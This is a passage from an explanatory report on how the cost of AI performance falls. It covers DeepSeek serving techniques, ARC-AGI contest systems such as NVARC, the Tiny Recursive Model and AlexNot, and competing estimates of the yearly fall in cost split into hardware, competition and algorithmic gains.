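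With a million tokens of text, V4 Flash uses 10% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 7% as much memory for earlier tokens. ARC attempts are far shorter, so the saving in operations there is probably between threefold, which is the reduction in active parameters, and tenfold. This saving is a true curve shift, but it is much too small to explain the 286-fold fall in the price per token since o3-preview.

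V4.1 Flash uses the same approach on input. Most prompt tokens pass through only the first half of its layers, so processing input takes 8 billion active parameters per token, while generating output takes 16 billion. The savings are largest in agent work, where the model repeatedly processes long files and records of its own actions, and smaller on ARC, where prompts are short. ARC Prize lists V4.1 Flash at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but gives no cost for that result.

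### Running the same model more cheaply

Serving methods can lower the cost per token with little or no change to the model's answers. Chips often spend more time fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic, and most of these methods address that problem.

**Batching** spreads that work over many customers. The chip fetches a set of parameters once and uses it to write the next token of many responses. Mixture-of-experts models need large batches because different tokens go to different experts, and each expert needs enough tokens to justify fetching its parameters. These models also have to move data between chips, so DeepSeek divided the experts into groups, which let the chips exchange data for one group while computing another. Its code for these layers ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines that did not overlap the two steps, which would lower the chip cost of that work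 by 33% to 42%.

Memory also limits how many responses fit in a batch. For each response, the chip stores data computed from all earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache. V4.1 Flash needs 890 bytes per token for the main part of this cache, about a quarter of what V4 Flash needs. A 35,000-token ARC attempt would take about 31 megabytes instead of 125, so 40 gigabytes of spare memory could hold about 1,300 attempts instead of 320.

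**Prompt caching** saves these notes for later requests with the same opening. Artificial Analysis reports that DeepSeek discounts cached input by about 98%, compared with 90% at most companies. The discount matters a lot for agents but very little for ARC. At V4 Flash's launch price of 14 cents per million input tokens, the input for two attempts of 6,000 tokens each would cost about 0.17 cents. Reusing the first attempt's prompt could save about half of that, or 4% of the two-cent bill.

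**Speculative decoding** reduces the number of times the large model has to run. As *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains, a small module drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. In V4.1 Flash, the module drafts five tokens. If the large model accepts the first three and corrects the fourth, one run produces four tokens. Checking several tokens takes little more time than writing one, because the chip can use many of the same parameters for all of them.

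Speculative decoding makes the chip do more arithmetic in total, because some drafted tokens are discarded. It lowers the cost by using idle capacity, so it works best when the chips aren't fully busy. DeepSeek's system adjusts how many drafted tokens it checks according to how busy the chips are.

**Low-precision arithmetic** stores numbers with fewer bits. V4 uses four bits for its expert parameters, which allows only 16 values before scaling. DeepSeek applies this rounding during the last part of training so that the model adapts to the errors. Four-bit storage takes half the memory of eight-bit storage, but current chips do V4's mixed four- and eight-bit arithmetic no faster than pure eight-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do it a third more efficiently. In the step that picks relevant entries for attention, lower precision doubled the speed and kept 99.7% of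 the choices the same.

Prompt caching removes computation, but most of the other savings come from better use of chips and memory. These can still lead to large price cuts, as with the released o3. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the o3 savings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from any one method or from a lower margin.

### Checking a rule before answering

A refinement loop is a program that runs around a model and makes it correct its own proposals. ARC tasks suit this method because each one comes with solved examples. The loop works as follows:

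1. The model proposes a rule, either in words or as computer code.
2. The loop applies the rule to the example inputs.
3. It compares the results with the known outputs.
4. If any cell is wrong, it sends the error back and asks for a revision.
5. When the rule fits every example, or the budget runs out, it applies the best rule to the test input.

In the toy puzzle with one coloured cell, a model might first generate the rule "make the whole grid blue", which fits the blue example but fails on the yellow one. Given that failure, the model can revise the rule to "fill the grid with its one colour". A wrong rule can still fit every example when there are only a few.

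Chollet and colleagues describe two public systems that keep many candidate rules and improve the best ones. Jeremy Berman's system writes the rules in English, while Eric Pang's writes them in Python and saves useful code in a library to reuse later.

Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro is the best-documented commercial case. ARC Prize verified that it raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task.

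The loop therefore made each task 38 times as expensive, but it may still have been a cheaper way to reach the same score than simply drawing more samples. If extra samples helped Gemini 3 Pro as little as they helped o3-preview, spending 38 times as much on them would have raised its score to only about 44%. This comparison is rough because o3-preview is a different model and its gains were measured on an easier benchmark.

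The ordinary GPT-5.2, without an added program, soon came within about a point of Poetiq's score at about a sixteenth of the cost. Reasoning models already do some checking and revision in their own text, and Chollet and colleagues expect companies to build more general refinement into their services. Adding a program can show that a model can reach a score, but this evidence suggests that the large savings come when a later model needs less help.

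### Paying in training instead

Reinforcement learning and distillation raise the one-time cost of training to lower the cost of each task. Ord compared o1's inference curve on AIME with OpenAI's matching chart for training to estimate how much more reinforcement learning would match a given increase in inference. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, which on the logit scale is half the gain from a hundred times more inference. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

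This can still pay off at scale. Suppose a company spends $1 million on reinforcement learning and its model then needs $1 of inference per task. At Ord's rate, spending $100 million instead would reduce that to 10 cents. The extra $99 million would pay for itself after 110 million tasks, which is far more than any benchmark contains but not many for a popular commercial model.

Epoch AI doubts the rate at which training computation replaces inference computation, because OpenAI's charts have only a few points and training methods have probably improved since o1. It cites a smaller study in which a better reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as a standard one. If o1's training curve had been twice as steep, a 100-fold increase in training computation would have replaced a 100-fold increase in inference computation.

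Some improvements reduce the computation needed both to train a model and to run it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. By that rule, V4 Pro's main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens. V4.1 Flash's took about 4.3 × 10²⁴, with 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens. V4.1 Flash therefore needed less than half as much computation to train and needs about a third as much to generate each token.

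DeepSeek is generous in calling the two models' performance "fully on par" at this stage, which it credits to better training data. V4.1 Flash scored lower than V4 Pro on 12 of the 16 text tests that DeepSeek lists, and 13 points lower on one test of factual knowledge. But it did better on both coding tests, so at least some skills became cheaper without a larger main training run. These figures don't include the later reinforcement learning and distillation, for which DeepSeek used more than 40 teacher models and millions of simultaneous practice environments.

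## How do small purpose-built systems solve ARC tasks for cents?

ARC Prize runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Every entry gets the same chips for the same limited time, and no provider sets a price. So within one year's contest, a higher score must come from a better system or better use of the chips, not from cheaper hardware or a provider's smaller profit margin.

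### A contest with a fixed budget

The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system built for the contest, gives the limits as four NVIDIA L4 chips and 12 hours for 240 tasks, half of them semi-private and half private. ARC Prize's 2025 rules list the value of this computation as about $50, or 21 cents per task, which ARC Prize rounds to 20 cents.

That figure is an upper limit. ARC Prize gives the same figure for both the winning entry, which scored 24.0%, and the fifth-placed entry, which scored 6.5%, although either may have finished early and so cost less. The figure also depends on a rental rate of about $1.04 per chip-hour.

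Entries run offline, which rules out the leading commercial models. Teams may use an open-weight model if it fits on the chips. DeepSeek V4 Flash does not fit in its published form, because it takes 167 gigabytes and four L4 chips have 96 gigabytes of memory in total.

During the 2025 contest, the live rankings showed scores on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize scored the private tasks only once, after the contest closed and teams had published their code. Teams could not adjust their systems in response to the private scores, so those scores are the ARC-AGI-2 results best protected against overfitting.

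### Training on the puzzle in front of it

The top three entries of 2025 all built on test-time training or on combinations of several systems. An ordinary language model reads a puzzle's solved examples in its prompt, but its parameters stay the same. Test-time training changes the parameters for each puzzle before the model answers:

1. Before the contest, the developers fine-tune a model on many ARC-like puzzles, which teaches it the format and common concepts.
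2. When a new puzzle arrives, a program turns its solved examples into practice problems. With three examples, it can hide one output and ask the model to predict it from the other two.
3. The program makes more practice problems by rotating or reflecting all the grids, or by swapping colours throughout. Three examples in eight orientations give 24 problems before any colour swaps.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the hidden outputs more likely.
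5. The adjusted model answers the real test grid. It can also answer rotated and recoloured copies, after which the program reverses those changes and picks the most common grids.
6. The program discards the adjustments and starts the next puzzle from the original model.

Swapping colours in the toy puzzle with one coloured cell produces practice problems in which the same rule applies to colours absent from the examples. Training on these problems makes the model more likely to learn "fill the grid with its one colour" instead of "make the grid blue".

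According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, test-time training made fine-tuned models up to six times as accurate on ARC. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% on the public validation tasks, and 61.9% when combined with a system that writes programs. The Decoder reports that the researchers found three components crucial: the initial fine-tuning, the design of the practice problems, and training parameters separately for each puzzle.

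In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) found that voting over answers to transformed copies of each task raised accuracy on the private ARC set 2.6-fold. Fine-tuning at test time raised it about threefold again, for a combined gain of nearly eightfold.

Both techniques need extra computation for each puzzle, so the gains alone don't prove a curve shift. The contest is a stricter test because it limits total computation. Its 48 chip-hours, divided among 240 tasks, allow 12 chip-minutes per task, and time spent on training can't be used to draw more samples. Test-time training produced the top scores under those conditions in both 2024 and 2025, which is good evidence that it was a better use of the time than the alternatives entrants had found.

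### How NVARC won in 2025

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA won the 2025 contest as NVARC, scoring 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. NVIDIA describes this as the public leaderboard score, but Chollet and colleagues list it as the private result.

NVARC combined a language model, trained further at test time, with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network that repeatedly revises its answer. The language model has four billion parameters and follows an approach that another team, the ARChitects, used in 2024. NVARC's main addition was a large set of synthetic training puzzles.

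Synthetic puzzles help because ARC-AGI-2 has only 1,000 public training tasks, whose rules cover a small part of what a hidden task might require. A model that has practised many more combinations of rules starts closer to the right answer, so the few minutes of training on each hidden task can achieve more. Most of that practice happens before the contest and doesn't count toward the 20 cents.

The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had replaced their 2024 model, which wrote grids one token at a time, with one that fills in hidden parts of a grid and then revises the result. Cole and Osman's team, MindsAI, came third with 12.64% on the private tasks. ARC Prize gives 15.42% in a separate description of the system, a figure that probably comes from the semi-private rankings.

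NVIDIA's claim that NVARC outperforms far larger and more expensive models holds for some of them, such as GPT-5.1, which scored 17.6% on the semi-private tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than NVARC on those tasks, at 37.6%, but it cost $2.20 per task, about 11 times as much.

### The 2026 results

Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2026, according to Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen earned this score on hidden tasks in an offline test.

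Chen's result is equivalent to solving 109.5 of 120 tasks. Fractions are possible because a system can solve one test grid of a task and miss another. The standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the 67-point gain over NVARC is far too large to be due to chance.

The cost comparison is less certain because neither news report gives the hardware, the budget or a cost per task, and ARC Prize's 2026 rules page, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, left the hardware limits to be announced at launch. A developer who posts as evilmathkid described the contest as 12 hours on four L4 chips, the same as in 2025. However, ARC Prize's set-up instructions, apparently for the separate ARC-AGI-3 track, let entrants choose other chips, including the RTX 6000, and the ARC-AGI-2 track may have offered a similar choice.

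If the 2025 limits still applied, Chen's system scored 91% for at most 21 cents per task. A year earlier, a system with the same budget scored 24%. In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest commercial model, scored 61.4% on the semi-private tasks for 4 cents each. Chen's system may have cost more per task, but it scored about 30 points higher.

A higher score on the same budget shifts the curve, but it does not show how much computation the shift saves. Going from 24.03% to 91.25% is a rise of about 3.5 on the logit scale. With a slope of 1, that would mean reaching 24% with about 3,000 times less computation. With the slope of 0.36 from o3-preview's repeated samples, the saving would be a factor of about five billion, which is absurd. To measure the saving directly, someone would have to rerun Chen's system with less and less time until its score fell to 24%.

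Faisal doesn't describe Chen's method, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better use of the 12 hours. Some could have come from stronger open-weight models. The winning solutions are open source and run offline, so other researchers can test this by running a 2026 system with a 2025 model.

Another 2026 result comes from a network trained from scratch, so there is no starting model to account for. The network has 76 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as NVARC's language model, and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is about 12 points above NVARC's private result, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks if the leaderboard again used semi-private ones. Faisal gives no training cost for the network.

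### A small network that revises its answer

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the contest's top paper award in 2025. It has seven million parameters and writes no text. Instead, it keeps three sets of numbers: x for the puzzle, y for its current answer and z for working memory. One network, f, updates both the memory and the answer:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

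y ← f(y, z)

The network first updates its memory using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the new memory to revise the answer. Together, these two stages make one improvement step, and TRM takes up to 16 such steps. During training, the correct answer guides every step, not just the last one, so the network learns to repair a partly wrong grid.

TRM runs the same small network repeatedly, so it can calculate in many stages without a separate set of parameters for each. Chollet and colleagues report public-set scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

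In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde objects to calling TRM a seven-million-parameter model, because TRM also learns an embedding for each puzzle, a list of numbers that identifies it. According to mvakde, these embeddings total more than 100 million weights. TRM uses the same seven million parameters on every puzzle, so that figure is a fair guide to the computation per step, but not to how much the system can store.

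TRM's original training is also hard to fit into a 12-hour contest. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) therefore trained the network in advance and fine-tuned it on the hidden tasks during the contest. The model scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks before the contest and 6.67% on the semi-private tasks under contest limits. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked better than fine-tuning only the puzzle embeddings or a small add-on to the network. Fine-tuning within the time limit did not quite match full training from scratch.

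Longer training can raise the score without a new design. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports about 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks after 200,000 passes through the training data. Earlier training had reached about 8% after 100,000 passes. Trelis also added a dataset, so the gain reflects both more training and more varied puzzles. A cost per task that counted only the final answers would leave out both changes.

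### 400 puzzles for 67 cents

mvakde reached almost the same ARC-AGI-1 score as TRM with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and no recursion. It scored 44% on the 400 public evaluation tasks after about an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Renting the card cost 67 cents, including training from scratch and answering every task. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

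The network trains on the solved examples of the evaluation puzzles and on other ARC puzzles, but never on the hidden test outputs. It learns an embedding for each puzzle, which lets one set of parameters handle 400 different rules. It also encodes each cell's position in three dimensions, whereas a language model normally processes a grid as one long line of text.

The score fell to 24% without the puzzle embeddings, and to the same level when mvakde replaced the three-dimensional positions with one-dimensional ones. Both weakened versions stopped improving at about 25%, so a larger budget could not easily have made up for a less suitable way of representing grids in this system.

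Both cheaper computer rental and shorter runs can lower a small project's costs. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde reported that an earlier version scored 27.5% for $2 after two hours of training. The cost later fell threefold, mostly because the implied rental rate fell from $1 to about 45 cents an hour. The running time fell only from two hours to 1.5. Better methods explain the 16.5-point rise in score over the same period. mvakde credits a more modern architecture, more varied data and twice as many layers.

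mvakde also calculated that the earlier version was 333 times cheaper than TRM, which implies a cost of roughly $670 for TRM. The later version is then about 1,000 times cheaper than TRM at nearly the same score on the same public tasks. Part of that gap may again come from different chips and rental rates.

The average cost is 0.17 cents per task (67 cents divided by 400), but it depends on training on all the puzzles together, so nobody could get a single new puzzle solved for that price. When mvakde trained on each puzzle separately, the score dropped to 20%.

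CompressARC, another system from the 2025 contest, trains a new 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle and uses no other data. It scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, so 400 puzzles would take about 133 hours. Sharing the training across puzzles therefore saves time and raises the score, but the customer must have many puzzles ready at once. For this reason, mvakde now reports the total cost of the run.

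The transformer's 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks may overstate how well it would do on the hidden ones, because the public tasks can be much easier. The score may also be inflated because the developer could compare designs by their public scores, even though the network never trained on the answers.

BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter network built by the company Pathway, answers new puzzles without retraining. It reasons by repeatedly updating an internal memory instead of writing text. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a score of 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks at a calculated cost of 0.07 cents each. That is less than half the cost per task of mvakde's transformer, but the figure excludes the cost of training, and BDH-CQ scores 14.5 points lower.

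TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* compares BDH-CQ with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, which scored 34.2% for 0.8 cents. Before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, the cost gap would have been about 57-fold instead of 11-fold. The scores may not be comparable because Luna's score probably comes from semi-private tasks.

### Solving puzzles without a neural network

AlexNot costs far less per task than any of these systems and uses no neural network. Case and Danger built it to search for short programs that turn the example inputs into their outputs (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026).

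AlexNot treats a good rule as a form of compression, searching for programs that are short and make few errors on the examples. A program that lists every cell of every example output can fit the examples perfectly, but it is long and useless on a new grid. "Fill the grid with its one colour" fits just as well and is much shorter. The search is evolutionary: it changes and recombines promising candidates, guided by hand-built pattern-matchers for basic concepts.

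AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 16 out of 120. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task for 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, over 5,000 times less than contest entries cost. They compare AlexNot's score with the top three private scores of 2025, but AlexNot was tested on public tasks that its developers could study.

The exact cost depends on an unusually low price for processor time, about 0.4 cents an hour. At five cents an hour, 30 seconds would cost 0.04 cents, roughly 480 times less than the contest's 20 cents. The cost would be higher still if priced as a share of the contest machine, where AlexNot finished all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. That works out at up to 0.14 cents per task, even though the machine's expensive graphics chips were barely used. Depending on which of the three prices is used, the saving ranges from about 140-fold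 to more than 5,000-fold.

Five minutes is less than 1% of the contest's 12 hours, so Case and Danger could run AlexNot and NVARC together, which scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's 24.03% comes from the private tasks, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough estimate of what AlexNot added. It still suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles, and that a short search can solve some tasks at almost no extra cost.

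### What the cost per task leaves out

These systems show improvements in method more clearly than commercial prices do. In the contest, a team can't raise its score by renting more chips, and an outsider can rerun the published code. Some gains still come from running the same calculations faster. For example, the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes rewriting parts of the attention software to use the L4 chips more efficiently. This allows more training within 12 hours, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed for a given score.

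The costs also cover different parts of the work:

| System | Score and task set | Cost per task | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.0%, ARC-AGI-2 private | $0.20 | Base model, synthetic puzzles, earlier fine-tuning |
| AlexNot | 13.3%, ARC-AGI-2 public | $0.000035 | Design of the pattern-matchers |
| mvakde's transformer | 44%, ARC-AGI-1 public | $0.0017 | Earlier experiments |
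| BDH-CQ | 29.5%, ARC-AGI-1 public | $0.0007 | Training |

In the long run, commercial prices have to recover some of a company's development costs, but a contest budget does not. Suppose a team spends $24,000 on synthetic puzzles and experiments before entering. Spread over the 240 contest tasks, that is $100 per task, or 500 times the official cost. A company can spread the cost of training a general-purpose model over billions of requests, but a system that solves only ARC-like grids has few other uses.

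Some of these methods may work on other problems. Test-time training can help when a problem comes with solved examples, and Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to recover equations from measurements taken over time. But each new use needs its own training data or pattern-matchers. DeepSeek V4 Flash can write software and answer science questions without that work, so its 4 cents per ARC-AGI-2 task pays for a much more general system.

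## How fast do costs fall on other benchmarks, and how much of it is algorithmic?

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Most come from science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, where researchers have scores and prices for far more models than on ARC-AGI. The estimates differ largely because they measure different costs and track different AI models. In the most careful attempt to separate better algorithms from cheaper chips and more competitive pricing, algorithms account for about a threefold fall in cost each year, but that figure has a wide margin of error.

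### The price of a token at a fixed score

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price per million tokens, blending input and output, of models that reached fixed scores on six benchmarks. They used the scores of well-known models as thresholds, listed each later model that reached a threshold at a new low price, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the threshold.

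The price of matching GPT-4's 33% score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, according to a line fitted to model prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. A year later Claude 3 Haiku reached the same score for 50 cents, and in December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% for 12 cents. The GPT-4 and Phi 4 prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's.

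The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's GPQA score of 53%, and its trend line has only four points. The price fell 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents that December, and the yearly rate extends that pace for another five months. The slowest rates cover longer periods. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from $3.25 to 12 cents in 18 months, or about 9-fold a year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were all recent and might not persist.

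### The price of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that includes both the length of the answer and the chance that it is wrong:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct

Cost-of-pass is the expected spending per correct answer, provided that the customer can recognise a correct answer and stop. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 8 cents. Gundlach and colleagues quote cost-of-pass as falling 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024. The rates on these two mathematics benchmarks differ by a factor of almost eight.

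Costs have fallen rapidly on coding benchmarks too. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and the model gets five rounds to write and improve its code. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task, while Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, reached the same score for 0.14 cents per task. Across score levels from 5% to 55%, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or fell roughly 65-fold a year.

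The estimated rate of cost decline depends on how one fits the trend line. For WeirdML, an ordinary regression, which treats all the scatter as variation in cost, gives a 33-fold fall per year. Treating all the scatter as variation in timing gives about 146-fold. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises with a shorter price history, the same two methods give 31-fold and about 3,200-fold. Little more than a year of data is not enough to tell which method is closer to the true rate.

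One estimate is that the computation needed to train a model to a given score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index fell about 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate tracks the smallest training run that has reached each score, and doesn't cover the cost of using the model. The weighted average across score levels is 57-fold a year and the median is 16-fold, but individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

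Critics took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. They also suspected that a few wastefully trained models, such as xAI's Grok 3, made some lines start too high. But leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average only to 44-fold and hardly changed the median, so this objection matters little. A better objection is that reasoning models reach high scores with less training partly because they use more compute on each answer. This counts as progress in training, but it can raise the cost per task. Even the defence of the method gave a best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

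### Two estimates from 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year. The underlying study, by Emberson and Roodman, switched from measuring the price of tokens to measuring the cost of completing tasks. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the study tracks how the lowest cost of reaching a given performance has changed since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

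Zhu's own estimate is far lower. It uses 21,024 list prices and places models on a single capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. The central equation resembles the ones that statisticians use to adjust computer prices for quality:

log(price per token) = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

The month effects show that the typical price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year (1.7-fold) from January 2025 to July 2026. The estimate ranges from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year, depending on how errors in the capability scale are handled and which benchmarks anchor it.

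Individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so nearly all of the index's decline comes from new models that are better but similarly priced. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

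Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Cost measured | Models followed | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens | Cheapest at each score | 9- to 900-fold |
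| Erol and colleagues | Correct answer | Lowest cost-of-pass | 3.2- and 24.5-fold |
| WeirdML | Task | Cheapest at each score | 33- to 146-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run | Best combinations of score and cost | 5- to 12-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Completed task | Cheapest at each level | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens | All models on sale | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |

The measured rate of decline depends heavily on the period. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports token-price trends from between April 2023 and March 2025. The data that Gundlach and colleagues used begin in April 2024, after the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA had dropped from $37.50 to 50 cents. It then took nine months to reach 12 cents, a decline of about 6-fold a year. Starting Epoch AI's price series a year later therefore brings its rate of decline within the range that Gundlach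 and colleagues found.

Cost per task can fall more or less than token prices because the number of tokens used also changes. Reasoning models generate more tokens, so a fall in token prices usually overstates the fall in cost per task. But in Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, token prices rose while the cost of reaching the same score fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

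Prices also tend to fall fastest for scores that models have only just reached. The first model to reach a score is often large and expensive, and cheaper ones follow within months. By the time many companies sell that level of performance, the easiest savings have already been made. In Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above the January 2025 median of capability fell only 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold above the 75th percentile.

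Averages fall more slowly than record lows because they include many poor-value models that few people need to buy. Zhu's main index counts every listing equally. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about 7-fold a year when unweighted and 21-fold a year when models with more traffic were given more weight. The subset is small and comes from one marketplace, but buyers there seem to have gained much more than the average of listed prices would indicate.

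The cost of the cheapest adequate model is the relevant measure for someone who already knows which model to use. A government statistician who wants the price level of the whole market needs something closer to Zhu's index, though neither figure shows why prices fell.

### A regression on benchmark costs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to answer that with data on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of AIME. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's benchmark database. For prices, they collected old copies of Artificial Analysis's website from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the lowest input and output prices any provider charged. They then multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of one benchmark run.

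A model whose price changed appears more than once, so the GPQA data have 138 points from 93 models. SWE-bench Verified has only 21 points from 19 models. The team dropped price increases, which it attributed mostly to cheap hosts that had stopped serving old models. Dropping increases but keeping cuts probably makes the measured fall a little faster. Repeated points for one model are not independent, so the margins of error may be too narrow.

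They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

ln(cost of a run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time in years

The term with b accounts for better models costing more. The coefficient c measures how cost changes between two models with the same score released a year apart, with cost falling by a factor of e^(−c) per year. On GPQA, c is about −1.67, so the cost fell 5.3-fold a year.

The main results use only frontier models, excluding any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. Without this filter, the measured falls in cost are slower.

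| Benchmark | Models | Fall per year, filtered (90% interval) | Fall per year, unfiltered (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
| Mock AIME | All | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| Mock AIME | Open-weight | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

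The paper summarises the filtered rates for all models as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall a year. The SWE-bench interval includes 1, so those data are compatible with no fall.

As with WeirdML, the estimate depends on the direction of the regression. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the score from time and cost. Solving it for cost at a fixed score gives a fall of about 16-fold a year on GPQA and 29-fold on the mock AIME, assuming the equation uses base-10 logarithms, the only reading that fits the other results. The published estimates of 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold come from the same filtered models. They are at the low end of what the data allow, because noise in the scores makes the equation behind them understate how much cost rises with score.

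The rate of decline also varies widely by score within a benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score and tracked the cheapest in each group. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. In the 40% to 60% group, the price dropped suddenly when they included all models but not when they included only open-weight ones, which they took as a sign of competition.

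### Splitting the fall into three parts

Because hosts of open-weight models compete on price, Gundlach and colleagues treat those prices as a stand-in for the cost of running the models. If the price of all models falls faster than that of open-weight models, they attribute the difference to shrinking margins. They then divide the open-weight trend by the gain in chip performance per dollar and call the remainder algorithmic progress:

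total fall = competition × hardware × algorithms

| Part | How to calculate it | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | All models ÷ open-weight models | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | From a separate estimate | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms | Open-weight models ÷ hardware | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | Product of the three | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall on GPQA and just under half on the mock AIME. The paper's "around 3×" comes from the similar algorithmic rates on the two benchmarks, 3.2 and 3.3. Competition looks minor on GPQA and large on the mock AIME, but its size is very uncertain because it is the ratio of two rates that could each be off by a factor of two.

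That uncertainty also affects the algorithmic rate. Its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year for GPQA and from 1.4-fold to 7.9-fold for the mock AIME. Over three years, the low end of the GPQA interval compounds to a fall of less than 4-fold and the high end to about 300-fold. The interval also leaves out any uncertainty in the hardware rate.

### The hardware correction

The hardware rate contains a small mistake. It comes from an Epoch AI analysis with a title that puts the improvement in performance per dollar at around 30% a year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 23% a year, and the right divisor is 1.30. Gundlach and colleagues instead took 30% to be the annual fall in cost, which means dividing by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Epoch AI later put the improvement at 37% a year, which gives a divisor of 1.37, between the two.

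| Hardware divisor | GPQA, filtered (90% interval) | Mock AIME, filtered | GPQA, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43, as published | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| 1.37 | 3.4 (1.6–7.0) | 3.4 | 0.89 |
| 1.30 | 3.5 (1.7–7.4) | 3.6 | 0.93 |

All the rates in this table are for open-weight models. Correcting the mistake raises the algorithmic rate by about a tenth, which is far smaller than the margin of error.

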